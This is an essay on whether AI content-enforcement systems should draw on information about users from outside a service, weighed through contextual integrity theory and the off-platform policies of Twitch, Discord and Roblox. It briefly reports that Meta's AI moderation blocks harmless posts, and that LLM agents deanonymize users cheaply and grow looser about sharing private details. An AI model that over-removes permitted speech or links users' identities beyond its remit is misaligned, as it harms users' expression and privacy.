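# Should enforcement AIs use information about users gathered outside the enforced context?

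## What the question is and why AI makes it pressing

Online services set rules for their users. A social network bans threats and scams, a marketplace bans counterfeit goods, and a children's game bans adults from asking players where they live. Someone has to judge whether a user has broken a rule and what should follow, such as a warning, a deleted post or a closed account. For most of the history of social media, automatic filters caught some violations and paid human moderators judged much of the rest. Companies are now handing that judgement to large language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. These models can also look up information about the user, which moderators rarely had time to do.

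An enforcement AI is an AI system that makes or recommends decisions about whether a user has broken rules and what the consequences should be. The enforced context is the service or community whose rules the system applies. It can be as large as Facebook or as small as a hobby forum. Outside information is anything about a user that did not come from their conduct in the enforced context, such as posts on another site, a court record, or an illness that a system has inferred from the user's writing.

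The case for using information from outside the service is that the rules exist to protect people, and a user's record elsewhere sometimes reveals a danger that their conduct on the service hides. The case against is that users accepted one community's rules and should answer for what they did under those rules, not for a personal history that an AI has pieced together, possibly from someone else's posts. Which argument is stronger depends largely on what the information is and what the system does with it.

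### Four kinds of outside information

Outside information may include a user's conduct in another community on the same platform, on other services, or offline, as well as public records. It may also include things a system infers about a user that the user did not state.

Reddit, a site made up of many separately moderated communities, shows how the first kind works. According to Social Media Today, when someone posts or comments in a community, its moderators can see that person's full profile history for 28 days, including the parts the person has hidden from other visitors. Whether information counts as outside depends on whose rules are being enforced. A comment in a different community is outside information for a moderator who enforces one community's rules, but ordinary evidence for Reddit's own staff, who enforce rules across the whole site.

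Conduct on other services includes posts on a rival network, a personal blog or reviews on a shopping site. To use any of it, a system must usually first do account linking, which means concluding that two accounts belong to the same person or that an account belongs to a named person. It is not always clear whether conduct took place outside a service. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes an AI that detected a fake sporting goods shop from its real logo, very low prices and suspicious web address. The shop's site was outside Meta's apps, but if an advertisement on Facebook sends people to a site, the site is arguably part of what the advertiser did on Facebook.

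Offline conduct and public records include convictions, civil judgments and newspaper reports. These are generally tied to a legal name rather than a username, so using them for a pseudonymous user requires deanonymization, a form of account linking that connects the pseudonym to a real identity.

Inferred facts are an unusual kind of outside information because they can be derived entirely from the enforced context. For example, a system may conclude that a player who writes about homework and bedtime is eleven, even though the player has not stated an age. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that researchers have known for some time that language models can infer personal attributes from forum posts. Such inferences count as outside information because they concern who the person is, rather than what happened on the service. Meta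 gives an example of an inference about what happened on the service, in which its AI prevented an account takeover by combining three events on the account. These were a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer.

### Three uses that are easy to confuse

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes moderation as a sequence. Classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) or users flag a post, a moderator or an automatic system reviews it and may remove it, and the user may then appeal. Outside information can enter at different steps, and its effect on the user depends greatly on which step it enters.

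Information from outside the enforced context can open an investigation. A tip from elsewhere leads the system to examine a user's conduct in the enforced context more closely, and if it finds no violation, it closes the case. The user has lost some privacy but keeps the account. Outside information can also be part of the proof that the user broke a rule. Or it can determine the penalty, as when evidence from the service itself establishes the violation and the user's record elsewhere turns a warning into a permanent ban.

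With human staff, different people often handle these steps at different times. A language model can read a report, search the web and return a ban in a single pass, which makes it hard to tell which step the search results affected. If a company allows outside information only for investigations, its system may still use that information to decide whether a user broke the rules.

### Two cases

Both of the following cases are invented.

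In the forum case, a member of a political discussion forum writes a heated comment about immigration. The comment breaks no rule, but another member reports it, and an enforcement AI reviews it. The AI searches the web and finds an account on another site that posts racial abuse and probably belongs to the same person. Next to that abuse, the forum comment starts to look like a veiled slur. This reading has some merit, because hostile users learn to phrase things just inside the rules, and a reader who knows their other writing will understand their code words better. But the account may belong to someone else, and even if it doesn't, the user may keep the two places separate and say on the forum only what it allows.

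In the children's game case, an adult plays an online game made for children, and the chat log contains nothing objectionable. A court record shows that the player was convicted of grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. If the record belongs to this player and not to a namesake, it is much firmer evidence than a guess about an account. If the AI waits for a violation in the chat log, a child could be harmed first. But there is no violation to judge unless the game's rules exclude people with such convictions, and a ban would rest entirely on something that happened elsewhere, perhaps many years ago. Watching the player's chats more closely would be a milder step, since it opens an investigation without deciding anything.

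### Why cost used to settle the matter

When human moderators made the decisions, companies had little need for a detailed policy on looking users up, because moderators had no time to search other websites for a user's past. In the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), doctoral researcher Tania Chatterjee describes moderators in India who routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, leaving 15 to 20 seconds for each. She watched their screens and saw them take the quick items first and leave the complex ones. On some platforms they tended to delete a post instead of making it less visible, because deletion took two steps and demotion took four.

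A moderator in Colombia, working for a subcontractor of Meta and of TikTok's owner ByteDance, similarly reported handling 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each, in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). The figures are not quite consistent, since 1,000 cases over eight hours would allow almost 30 seconds each, but even 30 seconds is too short to research a stranger. Companies did conduct longer inquiries into organised wrongdoing, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe investigations of scam centres and foreign influence campaigns. An ordinary user with one reported comment was in practice safe from that kind of investigation.

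An AI with a search tool removes this protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges developers $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus a fee for the text the model reads and writes. Five searches for each of the 1,500 items in an Indian moderator's shift would cost $75 before text fees. Searching on every upload would still be expensive, because users post more than 20 million videos a day on YouTube alone, according to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), and one search for each would cost $200,000 a day. But an enforcement AI only has to look up users whose posts a filter or another user has flagged. Even deanonymization, which could take a human investigator hours, took minutes and cost $1 to $4 a profile with the AI agents that Lermen and colleagues tested.

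The judging has become affordable too. In 2022 an expert told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that the computing needed to moderate videos with AI was prohibitively expensive. Two years later TikTok told the Bureau that automated technologies were removing 80 percent of the content that broke its rules.

### Meta's move to AI enforcement

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement across its apps "over the next few years", once tests showed them consistently outperforming its current methods, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. The new tools run on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and the contractors had included the consulting firm Accenture. Meta said that in early tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that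 no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, while cutting the rate of mistakes by more than 60 percent.

Meta said in its announcement that people would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. That suggests an AI may sometimes disable an account before any person reviews the case. Meta's move shows how much judging AI now does, but the announcement did not mention searching for users on other sites and is not evidence that Meta's systems do so.

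Language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company wants them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) takes these figures from the Financial Times, which also reported internal criticism that the rollout was too fast and that the models were blocking harmless posts. Meta rejected the criticism.

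*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises further accounts from Meta employees, which The Guardian published on 25 November 2026. Staff described "skeleton teams", some at half or two-thirds of their former size. They said that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often took down posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder than before to get such errors fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations. The Financial Times also reported both figures, from Meta's internal tests.

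The employees and the company may both be right, because an average across many rules and languages can improve while results on the hard cases get worse. Outside information is most appealing in those hard cases. When a system cannot classify a remark as a joke or a threat from the words alone, an obvious next step is to find out who made it.

The Star reports that ByteDance, Roblox and X are also promoting greater reliance on AI moderation, despite objections from child-safety specialists. One of them, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, expects safety to fall if AI replaces staff. Reddit has a tool that lets a language model remove posts without human involvement if a community's moderators allow it, according to Android Authority (2026). In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation must be temporary. Six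 years later, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, by two of the group's staff (York and McSherry, 2026), started from the premise that it is permanent.

### Counting mistakes

A claim like "13 percent fewer mistakes" is hard to interpret without knowing which mistakes the company counted. Precision, recall and base rate help show the differences between kinds of mistakes, and a shop's alarm gate is enough to explain all three terms.

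Suppose 1,000 people leave a shop in a day and 10 of them are carrying stolen goods. The security gate sounds for 8 of the thieves and for 20 honest customers whose tags the cashier forgot to remove. Recall is the share of true cases that the gate finds, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 8 out of 28, or about 29 percent. The base rate is how common true cases are among the people checked, here 1 percent. If the same gate is moved to a shop where 100 in 1,000 customers steal, then at the same rates it catches 80 thieves and wrongly stops about 18 honest customers. Its precision rises to about 82 percent.

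Much of what enforcement AIs look for is rare. Meta put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.15 to 0.16 percent in late 2025. If a system found every such item but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of everything else, almost nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Meta also reports that in one quarter it incorrectly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram, a figure it calls enforcement precision. The figure is the share of all content that was wrongly removed, whereas precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. It would allow up to 100 million wrong removals for every 100 billion pieces of content, and it doesn't show whether those were 1 percent of all removals or half of them.

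Base rates also affect how much a match with an outside account can be trusted. In the forum case, presumably few members keep a hateful account somewhere else. Lermen and colleagues point out that when a true match is very unlikely to exist, any proposed match is likely to be false. So if the AI found its "probable match" by running a search on every heated commenter, the match deserves less trust than if the user had already mentioned having an account on that other site.

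## Deciding whether the information may be used: the contextual integrity test

People describe their symptoms to a doctor or show a landlord proof of income without feeling that they have lost any privacy. But a patient would have good reason to be angry if the doctor described those symptoms to the landlord. Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech based her theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on this difference. Under her theory, a use of information respects privacy when the information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory is a natural test for outside information because most of it has left one setting for another.

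### How the test works

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Nissenbaum tried to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, a problem that the leading theories of privacy handled badly. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres, each with its own standards of justice. She argued that anyone who gathers or spreads personal information must do so in a way that is appropriate to its context and follows that context's norms of distribution. She developed the theory in *Privacy in Context* (2010), where she wrote that people care most that information "flows appropriately" and denied that privacy is a right to control information or to keep others from it.

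To judge a flow, an evaluator first describes it by five parameters, which Nissenbaum restates in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019). The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The information type is the kind of fact, such as a diagnosis or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition under which the sender may share the information, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal duty.

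An evaluator who leaves out one of the five can easily reach the wrong answer. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. The delivery team may ask for it after checkout. Another shopper in a chat about laptops may not, even if that shopper works for a courier firm, because that job gives them no claim to the address in this chat. The retailer's marketing staff may not ask for it either, although the purchase requires somebody at the company to know it.

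Next, the evaluator compares the flow with the established norms of the setting. If the flow departs from them, Nissenbaum presumes that the norms should be followed, because they probably reflect a compromise between people with different interests. But new practices can be better than old ones, so the presumption can be overturned. To decide whether to overturn it, the evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then ethical and political values such as fairness and free speech, and finally the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality spares patients embarrassment, but it also serves medicine, because patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. The purposes of medicine can also count against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor tells public health officials about an infectious disease.

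The five parameters describe how information reaches a recipient but not what the recipient does with it. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". Enforcement AIs give a good reason to add it, because a system that finds a player's court record may read the player's chats more closely or ban the player, and the five parameters would be the same in both cases.

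### The two invented cases

The forum case and the children's game case look alike at first because in both, an AI searches the web and finds something bad about a user who has broken no visible rule.

| Parameter | Forum case | Children's game case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A forum member who may have written racist posts elsewhere | An adult player who may be the person named in a court record |
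| Sender | The other site, which shows the posts to its visitors | The court, or a site that republishes its records |
| Recipient | The forum's enforcement AI | The game's enforcement AI |
| Information type | Opinions and abuse, plus the inferred fact that one person owns both accounts | A conviction for grooming a child |
| Transmission principle | Open to any reader, but under a separate account | Open under the court's rules on access |

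On a discussion forum, people generally expect moderators to judge a comment by its words, the conversation around it and perhaps the member's earlier comments there. *AppealMod* (2023) describes Reddit moderators who looked further when a banned user appealed, checking how that user behaved in other communities. They counted regular participation in the user's favour and further bad behaviour against them. But these moderators were reading one account's history on one site, after the user had asked them to reconsider the ban. The forum AI uses information from a member's account on a different site, when the member hasn't requested a review.

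The AI also creates new information by inferring that the two accounts probably have the same owner. Nissenbaum discusses a similar inference by Target, an American retailer that worked out from customers' purchases which of them were pregnant. She argues that the norms for information about pregnancy still apply when a company infers the pregnancy from purchase records it holds legitimately. By the same reasoning, the forum is not automatically free to connect the two accounts just because anyone can read them.

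The forum AI's search therefore departs from the established norm, and is justified only if it serves the forum's purpose better. It might help the AI recognise a coded slur, but every member would have to consider how the worst thing they have written anywhere could affect how their forum comments are judged. Since this comment broke no rule, and the forum can still act on the next one that does, the gain seems too small to overcome the presumption in favour of the norm. The answer could change if the member had linked to the other account from their forum profile, or if the posts elsewhere had threatened other forum members.

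The established norm is harder to identify in the children's game case. Schools and youth clubs in many countries check the criminal records of staff and volunteers, so people are used to organisations that look after children receiving this type of information. But players aren't staff or volunteers, and adults who sit on a playground bench don't normally go through a records check. People who apply to work at a school also know about the check beforehand. An AI that looks up a player without telling them departs from custom too, mainly in the transmission principle.

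The purposes of the setting separate the two cases. Parents let their children play with strangers in such a game because they trust the company to keep dangerous adults away. A grooming conviction bears directly on that purpose, which is enough to justify watching the player's chats more closely. A ban is harder to justify unless a published rule excludes people with such convictions. If players saw that rule and agreed to a check before joining, the information flow would resemble the one schools already use. Even then, only the part of the company that protects children would have a claim to the record, not an AI that handles refund disputes for the same game.

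### Arguments for using the information anyway

The simplest argument for letting the forum AI use the racist posts is that their author published them for anyone to read. Any forum member who came across them could tell a moderator, and it would be strange to make the moderator pretend not to know. Ignoring a true, public fact can also lead to worse decisions, sometimes harming the user. For example, a person's other writing may show that an alarming remark was a joke.

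Nissenbaum replies that information people can see in public still comes with norms about who collects it and how. Ten people who each see someone's shopping cart once don't threaten that person's privacy in the way that a company does by recording all ten carts. Similarly, court records affect privacy differently now that anyone can search them from home instead of reading paper files in a courthouse. An enforcement AI gathers scattered remarks into a file and gives it to a company with power over the person's account. Nissenbaum's reply shows that using public information is sometimes unfair, not that it always is. Someone who posts abuse elsewhere under the same name and photograph they use on the forum has a weaker complaint, because they have hardly tried to keep the two places separate.

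Contextual integrity recognises consent as a transmission principle, but the consent people give by accepting terms of service is flawed. Terms that say the company may consult outside sources do give notice to everyone who joins, and those who dislike them can go elsewhere. But Nissenbaum argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that clearer policies would not fix the flaw, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when signing up. An AI that searches the web makes this worse, since the company itself cannot know in advance what the search will find or what the model will infer.

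Most people don't read the terms they consent to. *Trust and Friction* (2025) is an interview study of the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. In a sample of 803 servers, 82 percent used the privacy policy that the Mastodon software generates by default. Some of the administrators interviewed had not realised they had a policy, and members admitted that they had at most skimmed it. A user's consent also doesn't cover other people whose posts the AI reads along the way. Consent means more when a company asks one specific question, such as whether an adult who wants to chat with children will accept a records check.

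A third argument is that hosts are free to decide whom they admit. Someone who runs a small community in their spare time may turn away a person they distrust without holding a trial, just as they may choose whom to invite to dinner. Some communities need this freedom to keep their members safe. Fediverse servers can refuse to exchange posts with servers they consider hostile, and users share warnings through the hashtag #Fediblock, which a group of queer women and other femmes started to call out a sexual harasser. If such a community had to ignore what its members know from elsewhere, it could not act against a known harasser until that person arrived.

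This argument is persuasive for small communities but weaker for larger hosts. *The new frontier of platform policy* (Marinett, 2021) studied Twitch, a live-streaming service that has acted on some conduct outside its own site since 2018. Many streamers earn their whole living there, so an indefinite suspension can mean losing their income as well as friends. A suspension that follows a public accusation may also seem to confirm the accusation. A company with that much influence over people's lives owes them more explanation than a dinner host does. Even when a host is free to exclude anyone, that freedom does not give it a right to investigate people.

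The argument from safety is the most serious, and there is evidence for it. *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that after Reddit banned whole communities and their members moved to fringe sites, users active on both Reddit and a fringe site behaved more antisocially on Reddit than those who posted only on Reddit. The difference grew over time and was larger for people who wrote more on the fringe site. So a user's conduct on one platform is some evidence of how they behave on another. Marinett adds that acting on outside abuse can deter it, keep abusers away from potential victims and make clear what a community will not tolerate. An abuser's wish to keep their past private does not seem to count for much against all this.

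Most of this argument is compatible with contextual integrity, because an evaluator has to consider the purposes of the setting and safety is often one of them. Its weakness is that it assumes the person under investigation is an abuser. When the AI starts its search, its only evidence is that someone reported a comment. The Reddit study compared groups, and many members of the worse-behaved group may have done nothing wrong. It also measured behaviour on Reddit, which moderators there could see without visiting any other site. Safety is a good reason to use outside information when the possible harm is severe and evidence inside the service would come too late, as in the children's game, but not to look up everyone who loses their temper about immigration.

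Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also raised a practical objection to giving platforms this wider role, which she described to DispatchLIVE (2021) as "conduct moderation" rather than content moderation. She worried that companies that struggled to moderate their own sites were extending their reach to the rest of people's lives.

### Costs to people who broke no rule

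An enforcement AI that searches for outside information affects many people it never punishes. If forum members know that a reported comment may lead to a search of everything they have written, some will write less, on the forum and elsewhere. Like the patients in Nissenbaum's example who avoid doctors, someone with a drinking problem may stop asking a support group for advice if a marketplace or a game might read the posts and draw conclusions. The support group would then lose a member because of another service's enforcement.

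Firm moderation can encourage speech as well as discourage it. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) describes research by Wadden and colleagues, who found that people discussing mental health were more likely to post in moderated spaces and more willing to share vulnerable messages. This supports moderating what happens inside a space, but it doesn't show that people would feel equally safe if the moderators also investigated their lives outside it.

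Account linking does the most damage to people who keep separate identities. A gay teenager may use one account with family and another with friends who know. A woman who has left a violent partner may need an account that he cannot connect to her name, and an employee may discuss working conditions under a pseudonym. None of them is deceiving anyone in a way that forum rules are meant to prevent. Once an enforcement AI has linked two accounts, the user can be harmed even if the company clears them, because the company now holds a record of the link that other people may obtain. Several Fediverse users interviewed for *Trust and Friction* recalled a 2023 case in which US federal agents raided an administrator's home and seized a server full of members' unencrypted messages.

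How much users fear this depends on who receives the information. *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* (2023) describes interviews about reporting abuse on encrypted messaging services. Most participants trusted the platform's moderators more than volunteer community moderators, whom they considered less trained in protecting privacy. One feared that a volunteer might use the information "to track down people". If a small forum runs an enforcement AI, the people who can read its findings may be volunteers, some of whom know the user.

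### What people find acceptable

The test depends on what people consider appropriate, so one way to apply it is to ask them. Researchers often do this with vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that vary in one or more details. Nobody seems to have published a vignette study on whether moderators may use a person's conduct outside the service, but three studies come close.

In the Fediverse interviews, 23 people responded to vignettes. They found it more acceptable for a server to collect IP addresses when the stated reason was moderation than when the server gave no reason. This suggests that many users consider enforcement a legitimate purpose. But the participants were not a representative sample, 14 of them were server administrators, and a logged IP address reveals much less than a search of someone's life.

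Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 20,976 invented social media posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States. Respondents' judgements depended mainly on the type and severity of the message, and less on contextual factors. Many favoured deleting hateful posts, but few supported making the author lose their job, even for extreme hate. Losing a job over a post is a penalty in one part of life for conduct in another, much like losing a forum account over posts on a different site. But losing a job is also a far harsher penalty, so respondents may have objected to its severity and not to punishing someone in one setting for conduct in another.

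In the third study, *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) asked 1,550 adults, a representative sample of Finland's population, how many innocent people software may flag when it screens passengers for possible terrorists and serious criminals. On average, respondents accepted a false positive rate of 14.7 percent for air travel, or about one innocent passenger in seven, and 9.7 percent for sea travel. The consequences for a wrongly flagged passenger were the same in both cases, so the gap supports Nissenbaum's view that norms differ between settings.

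Wernick and colleagues offer two explanations for such high tolerance. Finns trust their authorities unusually strongly, and people may find it hard to take account of privacy harms to others. If the second explanation is right, surveys may be a poor way to settle the rules for enforcement AIs. Most respondents will not expect the system to confuse their account with a racist's, so they may give too little weight to the interests of a member whose account is confused in this way.

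### Objections to contextual integrity

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), argues that courts using the theory would end up eroding privacy. One reason is that people can describe the same setting in different ways. Defenders of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' borrowing history confidential. But Diamantis had to show his driving licence to get a library card for his son, so the same comparison could let Google demand identification from everyone who searches. The same problem arises with the children's game, where the answer depends partly on whether the game is more like a youth club or a playground. Diamantis also objects that the second step requires judges to weigh values such as freedom, security and efficiency without any ranking among them. He expects the side with better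 lawyers, usually the company, to win such arguments.

One answer is to measure the norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that researchers have used vignette surveys to find out what a population considers appropriate, including for chatbots. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, doubt that this is enough, because individual preferences may miss the collective and ethical side of privacy. They recommend building and testing AI systems for particular applications, so that the developers know which norms apply. This advice suits an enforcement AI because it serves a known community with written rules, and its operator can decide before any case arises which kinds of outside information those rules make relevant. Deciding in advance would not remove the disagreement about values, but it would expose it before a particular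 user's account is at stake.

Another objection is that a presumption in favour of existing norms protects whoever benefits from them. If a gaming community has always ignored harassment that happens elsewhere, the presumption favours the harassers. Norms can also shift a little at a time. A company might begin by reading a user's history on its own site, then follow links in the user's profile, and finally search the whole web, with each step looking minor next to the one before. In a passage from her 2010 book that Diamantis quotes, Nissenbaum concedes that the framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". Diamantis adds that the errors accumulate in one direction. A company that loses a case can change its practice slightly and try again, while a practice that survives in court gradually becomes what people expect.

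Nissenbaum answers that the presumption is only a starting point. The later steps let an evaluator reject an old norm that serves the powerful, and she hopes that careful analysis will expose such norms as well as any other method could. This works reasonably well for bad customs that someone challenges, but less well for gradual change, because no single step may seem large enough to trigger the analysis. A company could reduce that risk by comparing each new practice with its original norms rather than with last year's practice. Diamantis allows that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available, and he does not defend a replacement.

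It can be hard to say in advance which norms apply to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web search, because an agent may work in many contexts at once and help to shape the norms there. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty from a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. Some participants wanted to discard contextual integrity and start again, while others thought its basic idea was sound and only its application had to change. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports experiments with groups of AI agents, in which agents that saw others disclose private details became more likely to treat such details as shareable themselves. If several enforcement AIs exchanged findings about users, their initial limits on sharing might weaken in the same way.

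Defenders can reply that the theory was designed to describe movement between settings. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies it to AI systems with long-term memory, such as an assistant that learns about a user's health while giving medical advice and later draws on it when drafting an email to a colleague. The assistant obtained the information legitimately, but carrying it into the other setting is a violation. The legal idea that data should serve a stated purpose captures only part of this, because it does not correspond exactly to senders, recipients and transmission principles. Nissenbaum has also dropped the requirement to compare a new practice with an older one, so an evaluator can describe the new flow and then directly assess the interests, values and purposes involved. Whether agents will respect the resulting norms is a separate question, which researchers have begun to test with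 benchmarks such as the one in *Capable but Careless* (2026). The operator of an enforcement AI can evaluate the flow before the system runs a search, and can withhold the search tool where the evaluation finds that the information should not be used.

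## What platforms' own rules allow

A few large services have published rules on when they will punish users for things done elsewhere. The rules differ widely in the conduct they cover and the proof they require, and most are written on the assumption that a person will investigate.

The streaming service Twitch was among the first to write such a rule. In February 2018 it added a sentence to its policies that let it act against people who harassed Twitch users on other sites or offline. Marinett points out that the sentence left unclear when Twitch would use this power. In the summer of 2020, many people in the games industry came forward with accounts of sexual harassment and assault, and one streamer collected more than 400 of them in a shared document. Twitch indefinitely suspended several prominent streamers named in these accounts, but it did not explain what it had checked or whether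 the accused had been able to respond. It published a much more detailed policy in April 2021.

### Which conduct counts

Twitch's *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021) distinguishes two situations. In the first, someone harasses a person both on Twitch and elsewhere. If a viewer abuses a streamer during a broadcast and continues on Twitter, Twitch may consider the Twitter posts when it judges the report about the broadcast. In the second, a serious offence happens entirely off Twitch, and Twitch may still suspend the offender. The 2021 list of such offences included deadly violence, terrorism, credible threats of mass violence, membership in a known hate group, sexual assault, the sexual exploitation of children, and threats against Twitch and its staff.

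The Twitter posts are outside evidence of a violation on Twitch, whereas an assault at a gaming convention is itself the violation.

Twitch does not investigate conduct outside this list unless it relates to an incident on the service, but it has lengthened the list. A December 2025 version of its *Community Guidelines* adds doxxing (maliciously revealing private details such as a home address) and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false emergency report). It also adds people who persistently spread harmful misinformation, which is surprising because a spokesperson justified the original list in 2021 by saying that its offences posed an immediate physical danger. The guidelines also allow Twitch, in exceptional circumstances, to suspend someone pre-emptively if their use of the service seems very likely to incite violence. In such cases, Twitch considers how reckless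 the person has been in the past, "on Twitch or elsewhere".

The chat service Discord, by contrast, has narrowed the range of off-platform behavior it considers. Its 2022 guidelines allowed it to consider membership of a hate group, illegal activities, and hateful, sexual or violent acts, according to PC Gamer's *Discord bans anti-vaccination content and misleading COVID-19 information*. The current policy, Discord's *Off-Platform Behaviors Policy Explainer*, covers only activity that physically harms other people or risks doing so. Shoplifting, for example, might have counted as an illegal activity under the 2022 wording but would not count now.

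Discord applies a wider test to communities that ask to appear in its public listings. They must not bully or harass people, whether on Discord or elsewhere. It seems reasonable to require less evidence of harm to take away a listing than to take away an account.

The broadest of these rules belongs to Roblox, a games platform popular with children. Roblox's *Community Standards*, in a version from November 2025, cover four groups of people under the heading of harmful off-platform speech or behaviour:

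- those associated with organised crime, extremist organisations or hate groups
- those who "harass, bully, discriminate, or harm others outside of Roblox"
- those who share other people's personal information or make false reports to the authorities
- those convicted of certain egregious crimes, or who engage in certain illegal activities or encourage others to do so

The second group could include a fourteen-year-old who insults a classmate in a group chat. Roblox presumably does not want to investigate every quarrel of this kind, and an earlier version of the rule said that Roblox "may" disable such accounts if someone reported them. But a human moderator applying a rule this broad will probably use common sense about which cases deserve attention, while an enforcement AI might apply it literally. Roblox revised several of its Standards in early 2026 but appears to have kept the off-platform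 category.

These rules give different results in the two invented cases. In the forum case, an AI links a heated but permissible comment to an account that posts racial abuse on another site. In *Twitch answers 6 urgent questions about its off-service misconduct policy*, Inverse asked about hate speech by people with no tie to a hate group, and the spokesperson replied that Twitch would enforce only against the listed offences. So on Twitch the racist posts could not justify a ban by themselves. They could affect how moderators read the comment only if someone reported them and they related to the same incident. Discord's policy would not cover them either, unless they threatened physical harm. Under Roblox's rule, they could be enough for a ban.

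In the children's game case, an adult whose chats are harmless has a conviction for grooming. Twitch and Roblox both list this kind of offence. Discord's narrower policy would probably cover it too, because its *Safety Policies* single out the sexualisation of children as harmful enough to justify considering off-platform behaviour. The three companies disagree about bullying and hate speech but largely agree about child abuse, as one would expect from the contextual integrity test.

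### How much proof the rules require

In 2021 Twitch promised to act only on a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that the accusation is more likely true than false. American courts use this standard in most civil cases. Twitch hired a law firm that specialises in workplace and campus investigations, but declined to tell Inverse the firm's name. It also enlarged its own team that works with the police, and promised not to act against an account until the investigation was complete.

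Under its guidelines, the company considers police action as one factor when judging whether an accusation is credible, but does not require an arrest or conviction. It also accepts material that the accused person uploaded and direct reports from victims with appropriate evidence. Screenshots from uninvolved people are generally insufficient without other support, because anyone can edit them. This would rule out much of what an AI finds in a web search, which often consists of reposts, cropped images and other people's commentary.

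Discord requires high confidence that the harmful activity took place and, separately, that the person responsible is linked to the account or server. Separating these questions matters because doubt about either one lowers the chance that both are true. Suppose an investigator is 70 percent sure that someone made a threat on another site and 70 percent sure that this person owns a particular account. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 49 percent chance that the account's owner made the threat. Someone who considered each question alone might believe that the evidence met Twitch's standard when it did not. At 90 percent confidence in each, the combined probability is 81 percent.

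A search could find most of the kinds of evidence that Discord once described as credible. Discord's *Addressing Harmful off Platform Behavior* (2022) mentioned public posts that it could confidently attribute to a user, police or legal requests, and coverage by reputable journalists. It said that such evidence might lead staff to open an investigation and review the user's activity on Discord.

Discord has slightly changed its standard of proof. Its *Off-Platform Behaviors Policy Explainer* (2024) required the company to "confirm" that the behaviour had happened, while the current version requires high confidence. The new wording may be more realistic, since investigations of events outside a company's own service rarely end in certainty, but it also gives Discord somewhat more room to act.

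Roblox's published rule sets no standard of proof, so a user accused of bullying somebody on another site cannot tell whether one screenshot would be enough evidence.

### Old offences and changed people

People change, and a search engine can still return a post they wrote fifteen years ago. Twitch and Discord both make some allowance for this, but neither sets a simple cutoff after which old conduct no longer counts.

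Twitch does not act on off-Twitch content created before 5 March 2018. Because this date is fixed, the period Twitch can examine gets longer every year, and by December 2026 it included posts more than eight years old. It is unclear whether the cutoff applies to offline acts, such as an assault in 2016, because the rule refers to "content" and Twitch applies its policy to people who committed severe offences before they ever used the service.

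Twitch may decline to act, or lift a suspension on appeal, if the offence happened long ago, the person has gone through a trusted form of rehabilitation such as a prison sentence, and Twitch investigates and finds no sign of a present danger. It allows no appeal for especially serious offences that endanger people physically, however much time has passed.

Discord counts the age of off-platform behaviour in a person's favour if it occurred more than five years ago. It also considers rehabilitation or punishment, whether the behaviour is happening on Discord now, and whether there is any sign of a material risk of physical harm. In 2022 Discord presented the age of the behaviour, rehabilitation and good conduct on the service as conditions that all had to be met. It now treats them as separate considerations and decides at its discretion. Someone who has served a sentence for something they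 did less than five years ago may therefore still benefit from having served it.

Discord looks for signs of risk both on and off its service, so an investigator who wants to be lenient may have to read more about a user's life than one who has already decided on a ban. An AI that can search with little effort could do this in every case. Users would then have a better chance of keeping their accounts, but less privacy.

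### Reddit and the history within one site

A moderator who looks at what the same account has done elsewhere on Reddit doesn't need to link separate accounts. It is still an open question whether a community should judge people by their conduct in other communities.

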